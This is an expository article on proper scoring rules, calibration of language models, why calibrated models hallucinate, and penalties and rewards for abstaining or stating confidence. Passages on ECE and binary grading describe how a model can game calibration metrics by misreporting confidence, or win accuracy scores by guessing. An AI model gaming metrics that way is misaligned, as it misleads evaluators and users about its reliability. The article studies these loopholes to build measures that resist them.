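# Proper scoring rules in training and evaluating language models

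## How scoring rules reward honest probabilities, and how calibration is measured

A scoring rule assigns a score to a stated probability once the outcome is known. If a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain, for example, the score depends on that 70% and on whether it rains. The rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Statisticians and meteorologists developed the theory for human forecasters, mostly between 1950 and the 1970s. Developers now begin training large language models by minimising a proper score over huge amounts of text. Some researchers also use a proper score to reward a model for saying how sure it is, or to grade its forecasts of real events. Most tests of language models only mark answers right or wrong.

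A scoring rule can be written as a loss, where lower is better, or as a reward, where higher is better. Changing the sign converts one into the other and does not affect whether the rule is proper.

### Three proper scores for one yes-or-no event

Let q be the stated probability that an event happens, and let y be 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Written as losses, in the form that Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use, the best-known proper scores are:

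- Brier score: (q − y)²
- Log score: −ln q if the event happens, −ln(1 − q) if it does not
- Spherical score: −q/√(q² + (1 − q)²) if the event happens, −(1 − q)/√(q² + (1 − q)²) if it does not

The first of these scores comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters were "hedging" or "playing the system" by predicting whatever would score well instead of what they thought would happen. His original formula adds up the squared errors over all the categories, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the one-event form above. Tilmann Gneiting, in lecture slides, credits the log score to I. J. Good in 1952. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the general idea of propriety to Good as well. They also rigorously generalize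 Leonard Savage's (1971) result on what all proper scores have in common. Their report became a standard reference after its journal publication in 2007.

The proof that the Brier score is proper takes one line of algebra. Suppose the forecaster believes the event has probability p. With probability p the loss is (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p it is q², so the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

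The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero at q = p and positive everywhere else. The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. For the log score, the term the forecaster controls is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is also zero only at q = p.

Here are the expected losses for someone who believes p = 0.7, next to a score that looks just as reasonable, the absolute error |q − y|:

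| Report | Brier | Log (in nats) | Spherical | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | −0.76 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | −0.73 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | −0.70 | 0.30 |

Reporting the believed probability of 70% gives the best expected score in the first three columns of the table, but not in the fourth, which shows absolute error. The expected absolute error is 0.7 − 0.4q, which keeps falling until q = 1, so anyone who believes an event is more likely than not does best by claiming certainty. Two proper scores can also penalize the same exaggeration very differently. Claiming certainty at 70% raises the expected Brier score by 0.09 but makes the expected log penalty infinite, because there is a 30% chance that the outcome given probability zero happens.

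There are infinitely many other proper scores, and the theorem of Gneiting and Raftery describes them all. When the score is treated as a reward, an honest forecaster's expected reward traces a curve as p varies. For the Brier score, this curve is −p(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 1/2. A forecaster who reports q while believing p earns, on average, the height at p of the tangent to the curve at q. If the curve is convex, its tangents never rise above it, so no misreport beats the truth. Any convex curve therefore yields a proper score, and any proper score comes from such a curve (apart from some technical conditions). Meteorologists often rescale a forecaster's score against that of a reference forecast to get a "skill score", but Gneiting and Raftery point out that the result is generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

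### Pretraining as a log score

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, developers run the model over existing text, and the penalty at each position is −ln of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This penalty is the log score with many outcomes instead of two, and its average is the cross-entropy loss.

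Scoring token by token amounts to scoring whole passages. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

−ln P(passage) = −Σ ln P(token i | earlier tokens).

If writers follow some phrase with "Monday" 70% of the time and "Tuesday" otherwise, a model that gives "Monday" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 nats, and one that gives it 0.9 has an average loss of 0.76, as in the table. The score rewards the model for matching how often a continuation appears in the text, which reflects how often something is true in the world only to the extent that the text is accurate.

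A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that claims made at 70% are true about 70% of the time. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that minimising a proper loss does not guarantee calibration. The true probabilities have the lowest loss and are calibrated, but training searches a limited family of predictors that usually doesn't include them. In the paper's counterexample, half the cases have label 0 and a feature x spread evenly from −3 to 1; the other half have label 1 and x spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of label 1 is therefore 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps, and the best such curve under the log score is badly miscalibrated. The same family contains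 a perfectly calibrated predictor, which always outputs 0.5, but it has a higher loss.

A predictor can be calibrated without reaching the global minimum of the loss. It is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs lowers a strictly proper loss. Suppose a predictor is right 60% of the time when it outputs 70%. Replacing every 70% with 60% would cut its Brier loss on those cases by (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01. Błasiok and colleagues extend this result to near-calibration and gentle relabellings. For squared loss, they show that the best gentle relabelling lowers the loss by at least the square of the "smooth" calibration error, a measure that changes only slightly when predictions change slightly. A large neural network can implement a gentle relabelling with a few extra layers, so a network trained until no such easy gains remain should be close to calibrated, though this last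 step is a heuristic about training, not a theorem. The argument also requires that no easy gains remain on new data. Older image classifiers, trained to fit small datasets almost perfectly, had low loss only on the training images and were overconfident.

Calibration does not make a model accurate. A predictor that always outputs the average outcome is calibrated but nearly useless. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a calibrated language model can still state falsehoods.

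### What base models are calibrated about

Claims that a language model is calibrated can refer to different quantities. Token probabilities are the model's raw outputs. The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways to phrase it, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different token sequences that give the same answer. Stated confidence is a number the model writes, as in "I am 80% sure". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) stress in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can do well on one of these and badly on another, and that users normally see only the written text.

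Multiple-choice questions are convenient for measuring the calibration of token probabilities, because a single token (A, B, C or D) gives the whole answer. Kadavath and colleagues used such questions to study calibration in 2022. Post-training turns a base model, which has only been trained to predict the next word, into an assistant. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report of 2023 compared the model before and after post-training and found that calibration was worse afterwards.

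*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) repeats the comparison on six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Expected calibration error (ECE), roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy, ranged from 0.04 to 0.10 for the base models and from 0.11 to 0.42 for the finished assistants in their usual chat format. The smaller Gemma model gained nearly nine points of accuracy, but its ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.42. Most of the increase in ECE came from the tuning itself, and the chat format added a little. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports the same direction of change in every language tested.

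Calibration of whole answers is more surprising, since the pretraining loss scores only individual tokens. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters open-ended trivia and mathematics questions. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the fraction of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 evaluations, nearly all base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were well calibrated, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

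Their explanation extends the relabelling argument. If a model assigns 70% to its most probable answer and is right 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by shifting probability away from every phrasing of that answer. But a language model produces one token at a time, so it has to start shifting at the first token. It can do so only if the network can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. Of the three links in this argument, only the equivalence between calibrated answers and having no such improvement left has a full proof. The other two rest on weaker theorems and on experiments.

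The account makes testable predictions. One is that reasoning step by step before answering should break calibration, because the network cannot predict its final answer before working through the steps. This happened on mathematics problems, where the base models were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right but won only a weak plurality of the 50 samples. The account also gives no reason to expect calibration from training on an objective other than a proper loss. Among three versions of one Mistral model, the base version and one fine-tuned on example answers with the log score were better calibrated than one further trained on preferences between pairs of answers. Nakkiran and colleagues also expect failures on questions unlike the pretraining text, such as those built around common misconceptions.

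Pretraining teaches a model to state "80%" confidence where a writer would have put "80%", which has no necessary link to whether the model's own answer is right. Consistent with this, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found calibration errors of 0.17 to 0.52 when they asked base models for a percentage, against 0.04 to 0.10 for the same models' token probabilities. The assistants did worse still when asked for a percentage, at 0.41 to 0.71. This test is harsh because models had to give their confidence in each of four options in turn, three of which are wrong; a model that said 96% for every option would have an error of 0.71. But Damani and colleagues asked only about the answer a model had chosen, and a Qwen base model still had an error of 0.53 on questions that require combining several passages, where it was right about 40% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness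 does not fix this overconfidence and often increases it.

Little of this evidence concerns the most widely used models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

### Splitting the Brier score

Suppose two models each answer 60% of a set of questions correctly. The first assigns a probability of 60% to every answer. The second assigns 90% to half of its answers and 30% to the rest, and these two groups turn out to be 90% and 30% correct. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but only the second model's probabilities help a user decide which answers to check.

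The Brier score registers the difference, and a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows where it comes from. Group the answers by stated confidence. Let group k hold a fraction w of the answers, with stated confidence q and actual accuracy a, and let ā be the accuracy overall. Then

average Brier score = Σ w(q − a)² − Σ w(a − ā)² + ā(1 − ā).

The first sum is calibration error. The second is resolution, or how far the groups differ in actual accuracy, and it is subtracted because it lowers the loss. The last term is the base uncertainty. For both models, the base uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the calibration error is zero. The first model has no resolution, so it scores 0.24. The second model has a resolution of 0.3² = 0.09, so it scores 0.15. A third model that gave every answer a probability of 1 would have a calibration error of 0.4² = 0.16 and score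 0.40.

Brier wrote in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies was not enough to show how useful the forecasts were. Language models add a complication that weather forecasters do not face. The event being forecast is whether the model's own answer is right, so the base uncertainty differs from model to model. A model with 95% accuracy gets a low Brier score even if it assigns 95% to every answer. Comparing Brier scores across models of unequal accuracy therefore mixes how often they answer correctly with how well their probabilities predict which answers are right.

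### Expected calibration error and its faults

Most papers report ECE instead. The evaluator sorts N answers into M bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and computes

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|,

where n is the number of answers in the bin. The result reads easily (0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten points on average), but it has several faults.

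Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how predictions are binned. Suppose a model makes half its predictions with 30% confidence and is right on 90% of them, and makes the other half with 90% confidence and is right on 30%. Its ECE is 0.6 with two bins but zero with one, because average confidence and average accuracy are both 60%. The choice of bins can also change how real models rank. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared image classifiers using 5 bins and then 2,000, and the relation between calibration error and predictive quality reversed.

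Expected calibration error is biased upwards in small samples. The measured accuracy in each bin differs from its true value by chance, and because the metric uses absolute values, high and low differences don't cancel out. A perfectly calibrated model with 1,000 answers spread evenly over ten bins would score about 0.03 instead of 0. Using more bins raises the score because each bin has fewer answers.

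Because of that bias, a forecaster can sometimes lower their ECE by misreporting. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give the example of events whose true probabilities lie between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who reports each probability exactly almost never repeats a number, so if ECE groups identical reports, every group holds one event and the error is at least 1/3. A forecaster who always says 0.5 puts every event in one group, and the error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Grouping reports into bins reduces the second forecaster's advantage but doesn't remove it. A language model can gain the same advantage by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

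ECE also ignores resolution. In the example of the two models with 60% accuracy, both have an ECE of zero. If the more informative model gave confidences of 95% and 20% instead of 90% and 30%, its ECE would rise to 0.075, which is worse than that of the model that always gives 60%. Its Brier score would be 0.156, still far better than the other model's 0.24. A model that is always wrong and always gives 0% confidence has a perfect ECE and a perfect Brier score. Scoring confidence alone therefore cannot ensure correct answers, which need a separate reward.

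### Calibration measures that cannot be gamed

Forecasters cannot improve their expected Brier score by misreporting their probabilities, but the score does not measure calibration alone. A perfectly calibrated forecaster of coin flips scores 0.25 however many flips there are. Researchers have therefore looked for a measure that goes to zero for calibrated predictors as the number of predictions grows, stays above zero for miscalibrated ones, and gives the best expected score to the true probabilities. Hartline and colleagues found the first measure that meets all these requirements exactly, for predictions made all at once on independent events. For each boundary between 0 and 1, they split the predictions into those below it and those above, add up (prediction − outcome) on each side, add the squares of the two sums, and divide by T², where T is the number of predictions. The measure is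 the average of this result over all boundaries.

It works because variances of independent events add. In any bin, the expected square of the summed errors is (Σ(r − p))² + Σp(1 − p), where r is the report and p the true probability. Summed over the bins, the second term, which is the noise, is the same however the events are binned, so a forecaster gains nothing by moving reports into a common bin. The usual squared version of ECE divides by the size of each bin, which makes the noise depend on the binning, so the forecaster can again gain by moving reports.

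On random samples of T questions, this measure even distinguishes between the two models with 60% accuracy. The expected error is 0.24/T for the model that always predicts 60% and 0.15/T for the informative one, which is each model's Brier score divided by T. The measure therefore still rewards resolution, but the reward shrinks as the sample grows, as it must in a measure of calibration.

Language models usually pick an answer and then report their confidence in it. This creates another loophole, because a model can change the event on which the evaluator grades its confidence by naming a different answer. Lu and colleagues close the loophole for predictors that assign probabilities to a fixed set of answers. They add a small penalty for wrong answers, at most 1/n for n questions. They experimented on image classifiers. The language-model studies described above all used ECE or a smoothed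 variant of it.

Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that when forecasters see each outcome before making the next prediction, no measure can both separate calibrated from miscalibrated predictors in the long run and always favour honest predictions. For example, a forecaster who said 50% for a run of coin flips and saw too many heads can improve their measured calibration by saying 50% again for a few events that are certain not to happen. The researchers construct a measure under which such tricks gain almost nothing. It takes a standard calibration error, subtracts an allowance for chance, and adds a small amount of the Brier score.

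## Why calibrated models state falsehoods, and why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A base model learns to produce text with the same frequencies as its training data. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that matching these frequencies makes a model state falsehoods, even if every sentence it learned from is true. Their example is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. Posts like this are common, so the model has to generate them too. But the rest of the data doesn't determine who ate what, so a new post the model makes up is almost certain to be false.

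### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary, unlike facts such as 572 < 120,523, which a model can work out by learning a rule. Their proof assumes a simplified world in which each training document contains at most one arbitrary fact and no falsehoods, and the model generates text without a prompt.

The model's expected hallucination rate then depends on how many facts the training data missed. In 1953, I. J. Good published a method, originating with Alan Turing, that estimates this from the data alone. The probability that the next fact will be new roughly equals the fraction of facts so far that have appeared exactly once. A fact removed from the sample is missing from the rest exactly when it appeared once, so the share of such facts estimates how often a fresh draw is new. If half of the lunch posts in the data appear only once, about half of future lunch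 posts will contain a fact that is not in the data.

A calibrated model gives about that much probability to statements it has not seen. It cannot tell which of them are true, and the false ones far outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods. With a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

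where n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when there are vastly more possible falsehoods than facts and the training set is large. "Miscalibration" here means a mismatch between how often the model generates pieces of information and how often they occur in natural text.

The bound also requires that no unseen statement be much more likely than the others. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without such an assumption, the error term grows with the training set until the bound becomes vacuous.

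### Generating is at least as hard as checking

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that respond to prompts and can answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. Both versions rely on a link between generating text and the simpler task of deciding whether a given text is valid.

Suppose a test consists half of valid texts, drawn as in the training data, and half of errors picked at random from a set E of possible errors. A language model can take this test if we count a text as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

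generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ is the miscalibration at that one threshold, which is the difference between the shares of generated text and training text that lie above it. Pretraining tends to make δ small, for the reasons given in the previous section.

The proof has two cases, one for each way the classifier can fail. If it accepts an error, the model generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice the error's weight in the test. If it rejects valid texts, the model gives them low probabilities. A calibrated model generates low-probability text about as often as such text occurs in the training data. Little of that generated text can be valid, because there are few valid texts and each has a low probability, so the rest must be errors.

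Birthdays absent from the training data are an extreme case. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Training cannot depend on a birthday that the data does not contain, so Kalai and colleagues treat the true date as if it were drawn at random after training. However the classifier labels such dates, it is then wrong half the time on average. The model's error rate is at least roughly twice the classifier's, so nearly every birthday the model supplies for these people is false.

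The authors define the singleton rate as the fraction of training examples whose question appears, with an answer, exactly once. In their model of arbitrary facts, with N training examples and again with 99% probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The "about" depends on the amount of data. For a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum is 18% with 100 million training examples but only 8% with one million.

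Putting more "I don't know" answers into the training data does not remove these errors. The paper describes a perfectly calibrated learner that memorises every answer it has seen. On other questions, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its error rate is close to the singleton rate, so no general lower bound on the error rate could be much higher.

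Some hallucinations need a different explanation. Most country capitals appear many times in the data, so the bound is uninformative for them, and models rarely get them wrong. Books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, in publication lists and indexes, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Models also miscount letters, because they process text as tokens that span several letters. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled out the word and counted one.

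The bounds apply to base models, and a model can avoid them by abstaining. A program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. It is miscalibrated in the theorem's sense, because it says "I don't know" far more often than the training text does. But a model that abstains can still estimate its own chances well. It could correctly give a birthday guess a 1 in 365 chance of being right and therefore decline to answer.

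### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Post-training could teach models to abstain in such cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Under binary grading, a correct answer earns one point, while wrong answers and abstentions earn none. A birthday guessed at random has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, and "I don't know" has no chance. If a question has a correct answer, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is.

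"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards, as they stood in June 2025. Nine gave essentially no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA (multiple-choice exams), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions). The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" would probably get 3 or 4 points because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could get 5 or 6.

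Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how much accuracy can hide:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

The older model, o4-mini, ranks first on accuracy. It falls far behind GPT-5-mini when one point is deducted per error, and GPT-5-mini leads whenever the penalty is more than about 0.08 points. With the one-point penalty, both totals are negative, so a model that declined every question would beat them both. The older model led in accuracy because it answered more often. When the prompt told the models to always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%.

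### Choosing the penalty

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0, and an error −t/(1 − t). A model with probability p of being correct can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

from answering. This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so answering pays only above the confidence threshold t. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, 75% needs a penalty of 3, and 90% needs a penalty of 9. Giving 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error creates the same incentive.

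This rule is related to the proper scores in the previous section, but it is coarser. It rewards a model for answering when p exceeds t and abstaining otherwise, so at t = 0.75 a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure both do best by answering. Averaging over many thresholds removes this coarseness and leads to rewards for stated confidence, the subject of the next section. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses the same rule on a different scale, cautions that an incentive does not ensure that a model's confidence matches its true chance of success.

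Exams have long penalized wrong answers. India's engineering entrance exams do, and the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to also state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. The best policy for when to answer depends on the penalty, so a model that isn't given the penalty has to guess how cautious to be. They also want open rubrics in the main benchmarks, because separate hallucination tests have had little influence compared with the accuracy scores that dominate leaderboards.

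### The four-model experiment

One experiment used a simple consistency check on SimpleQA to test which metrics would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The model answers twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. Each cell below gives the score without the check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Penalty 1, no rule stated | Open rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, penalty 1 |
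|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered ordinary accuracy for every model and raised every open-rubric score. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

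The second column of scores complicates the case for open rubrics, because the check improves scores more when the model isn't told about the penalty than when it is. Stating the penalty mostly helps the model without the check, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. The gains in the no-penalty column come from a different procedure, in which the instructions forbid abstaining and the model picks the better of its two answers.

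### Do models follow a stated penalty?

In that experiment, all four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. In other tests, models have responded much less. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 frontier models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with stated penalties from 1 to 100. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, though more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

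Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found the same on Humanity's Last Exam. They then applied the threshold themselves, discarding answers whose stated confidence was too low to justify risking the penalty. This improved the scores of all ten models in their comparison, and GPT-5-nano's rose from −0.69 to almost zero on their normalised scale. They conclude that the models have useful information about their uncertainty but fail to act on it. That is only partly right for these questions, because the models' stated confidence was far too high, which kept all ten scores negative even after the correction.

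The wording of the prompt may explain part of the disagreement. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models using the rubric of Kalai and colleagues. At a threshold of t = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, raising t made the models abstain slightly less. Someone who saw only a benchmark's abstention rates could mistake the effect of the reply format for compliance with the threshold.

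Moon also applied the threshold outside the model, to the model's own estimate of whether its answer was right, after using labelled questions to correct that estimate. At t = 0.5, the models answered 46% of questions this way, with 71% accuracy, compared with only 7% answered using the "I abstain" line. The correction did not always work on new material. At t = 0.75, models using a correction based on trivia questions scored worse on questions about less popular subjects than they would have by never answering.

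So a stated threshold is a weak control, at least in small models. Confidence does seem to matter. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that in all four models tested, the model's stated confidence helped predict whether it abstained. But there is no reliable way to move the cut-off by instruction.

Penalties work much better as training rewards. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on logic puzzles with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and minus a fixed penalty for an error. With a penalty of 1, wrong answers fell from about 15% to below 2%, and the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easier ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything. On competition mathematics, a larger Qwen model trained with a penalty of 10 had a wrong-answer rate of 2.75% instead of 11.4%,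 but declined 34% of the problems. A single model trained to adjust to the penalty stated in the prompt did so only weakly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which moderate rewards for abstaining reduced errors with little loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

### Objections, and benchmarks that penalise errors

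One of Wei Xing's two practical objections in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* is that users would abandon a chatbot that answered "I don't know" to 30% of their questions. The evidence for this is thin, because the 30% is an extrapolation (the 20% in the birthday example was hypothetical) and the only data on users comes from an air-quality project in which people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertainty. A developer could also choose a low confidence threshold for casual use.

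Xing also objects that estimating uncertainty takes extra computation, which is affordable in medicine or finance but not in a free consumer product. The consistency check does take extra computation, since it calls the model three times per question. This is less of a problem for a model that has learned to abstain without such a check, as GPT-5-mini did on most of SimpleQA.

Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a threshold, so a model that handles open rubrics perfectly could still misjudge how much caution an ordinary question calls for. Sorting replies into correct, wrong and abstaining leaves no category for hedged answers such as "I would guess 1912".

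A larger problem is that the experiment shows which methods a metric would favour, but not that laboratories would train differently if the metric changed. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the announcement of the preprint, asserts that models "will keep learning to guess" while the main scoreboards reward lucky guesses. Yet OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, with its lower accuracy and far fewer errors, when nearly all of those scoreboards still used binary grading, so scoreboards are evidently not the only influence on how laboratories train models.

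Some benchmarks have since begun to penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cites the preprint's argument and introduces a factual test whose main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Under this rule, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. In late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which drops questions that had become too easy, listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54. The rise cannot be credited to the scoring rule, since models also became more accurate over that year.

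Which model leads still depends on the metric. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply about 59% correct and only 5% wrong.

Artificial Analysis also uses the test in its general Intelligence Index, where accuracy counts for 10% of the total and the "non-hallucination rate" for 5% (Raschka, *AA Intelligence Index*). That rate is the share of a model's failures in which it did not give a wrong answer. A widely watched ranking therefore now gives credit for abstaining, but how confident a model must be to gain from answering depends on its record. If the two parts are simply added, a model that answers half the questions correctly and declines half of the rest gains from answering only when it is more than about 67% sure.

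## Training models to state how confident they are

When a model states its probability of being right, users can decide how much confidence they need before relying on an answer. A user might accept an answer to a trivia question at 60% confidence but check one about a drug dose even at 95%. Pretraining doesn't teach models to state these probabilities accurately, so researchers have tried to train them to do it afterwards.

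### From imitation to a scoring rule

Lin, Hilton and Evans made an early attempt in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. Each example paired GPT-3's own answer with a confidence equal to its average accuracy on that type of problem. This label is crude because it would attach low confidence even to 10 × 10 = 100, since GPT-3 usually failed at two-digit multiplication. On new problems with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208, the model's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.22, against 0.34 for a constant probability fitted to the training problems. On multiplication and division, it did no better than the constant. Lin and colleagues remarked that reinforcement learning with a proper score would be more principled, but supervised training was easier to run through OpenAI's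 interface.

Chat models soon turned out to state their confidence passably well without special training. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared the confidence stated by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the most common one. It used sampling because many chat models did not expose their token probabilities. On trivia questions, GPT-4's ECE was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for sampling. On questions about common misconceptions, both were poor, at 0.35 and 0.45. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each lowered GPT-4's ECE on science questions from 0.20 to 0.06. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues later reported less favourable results for stated confidence, but they used different, open models and a harsher test.

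Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, replaced the crude labels with a scoring rule. The model answers a question, writes "Confidence:" and then chooses a whole percentage from 0 to 100. Let w(c) be the probability that it writes confidence c, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The loss is

Σ w(c) × (c − y)²,

which is the Brier score the model would get on average by drawing its confidence from w. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected loss is Σ w(c)(c − p)² + p(1 − p). This is lowest when the model puts all its weight on the percentage nearest p. The training data therefore need only record whether each answer was right.

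Li and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The Llama model's average ECE over five datasets fell from 0.28 to 0.11. The Qwen model's average fell only from 0.38 to 0.29, and its ECE on school mathematics did not change.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

ConfTuner adjusts the confidence attached to an answer but gives the model no reason to find better answers. Reasoning models learn to do that through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several solutions to each problem and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The usual correctness-only reward is the same whatever confidence the model states. Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier score from it, a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons,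 gives an answer, discusses how uncertain it is and ends with a confidence q. It then receives

- 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is correct
- −q² if the answer is wrong

At q = 0.9, the reward is 0.99 or −0.81. At q = 0.5 it is 0.75 or −0.25, and at q = 0 it is zero either way. For an answer with probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

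If the model states its confidence honestly, q = p, the last term is zero and p² remains. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. If one candidate answer has a 60% chance of being correct and another has a 30% chance, the first is worth 0.36 and the second 0.09.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that some could not be answered from the text. They tested the model on other HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

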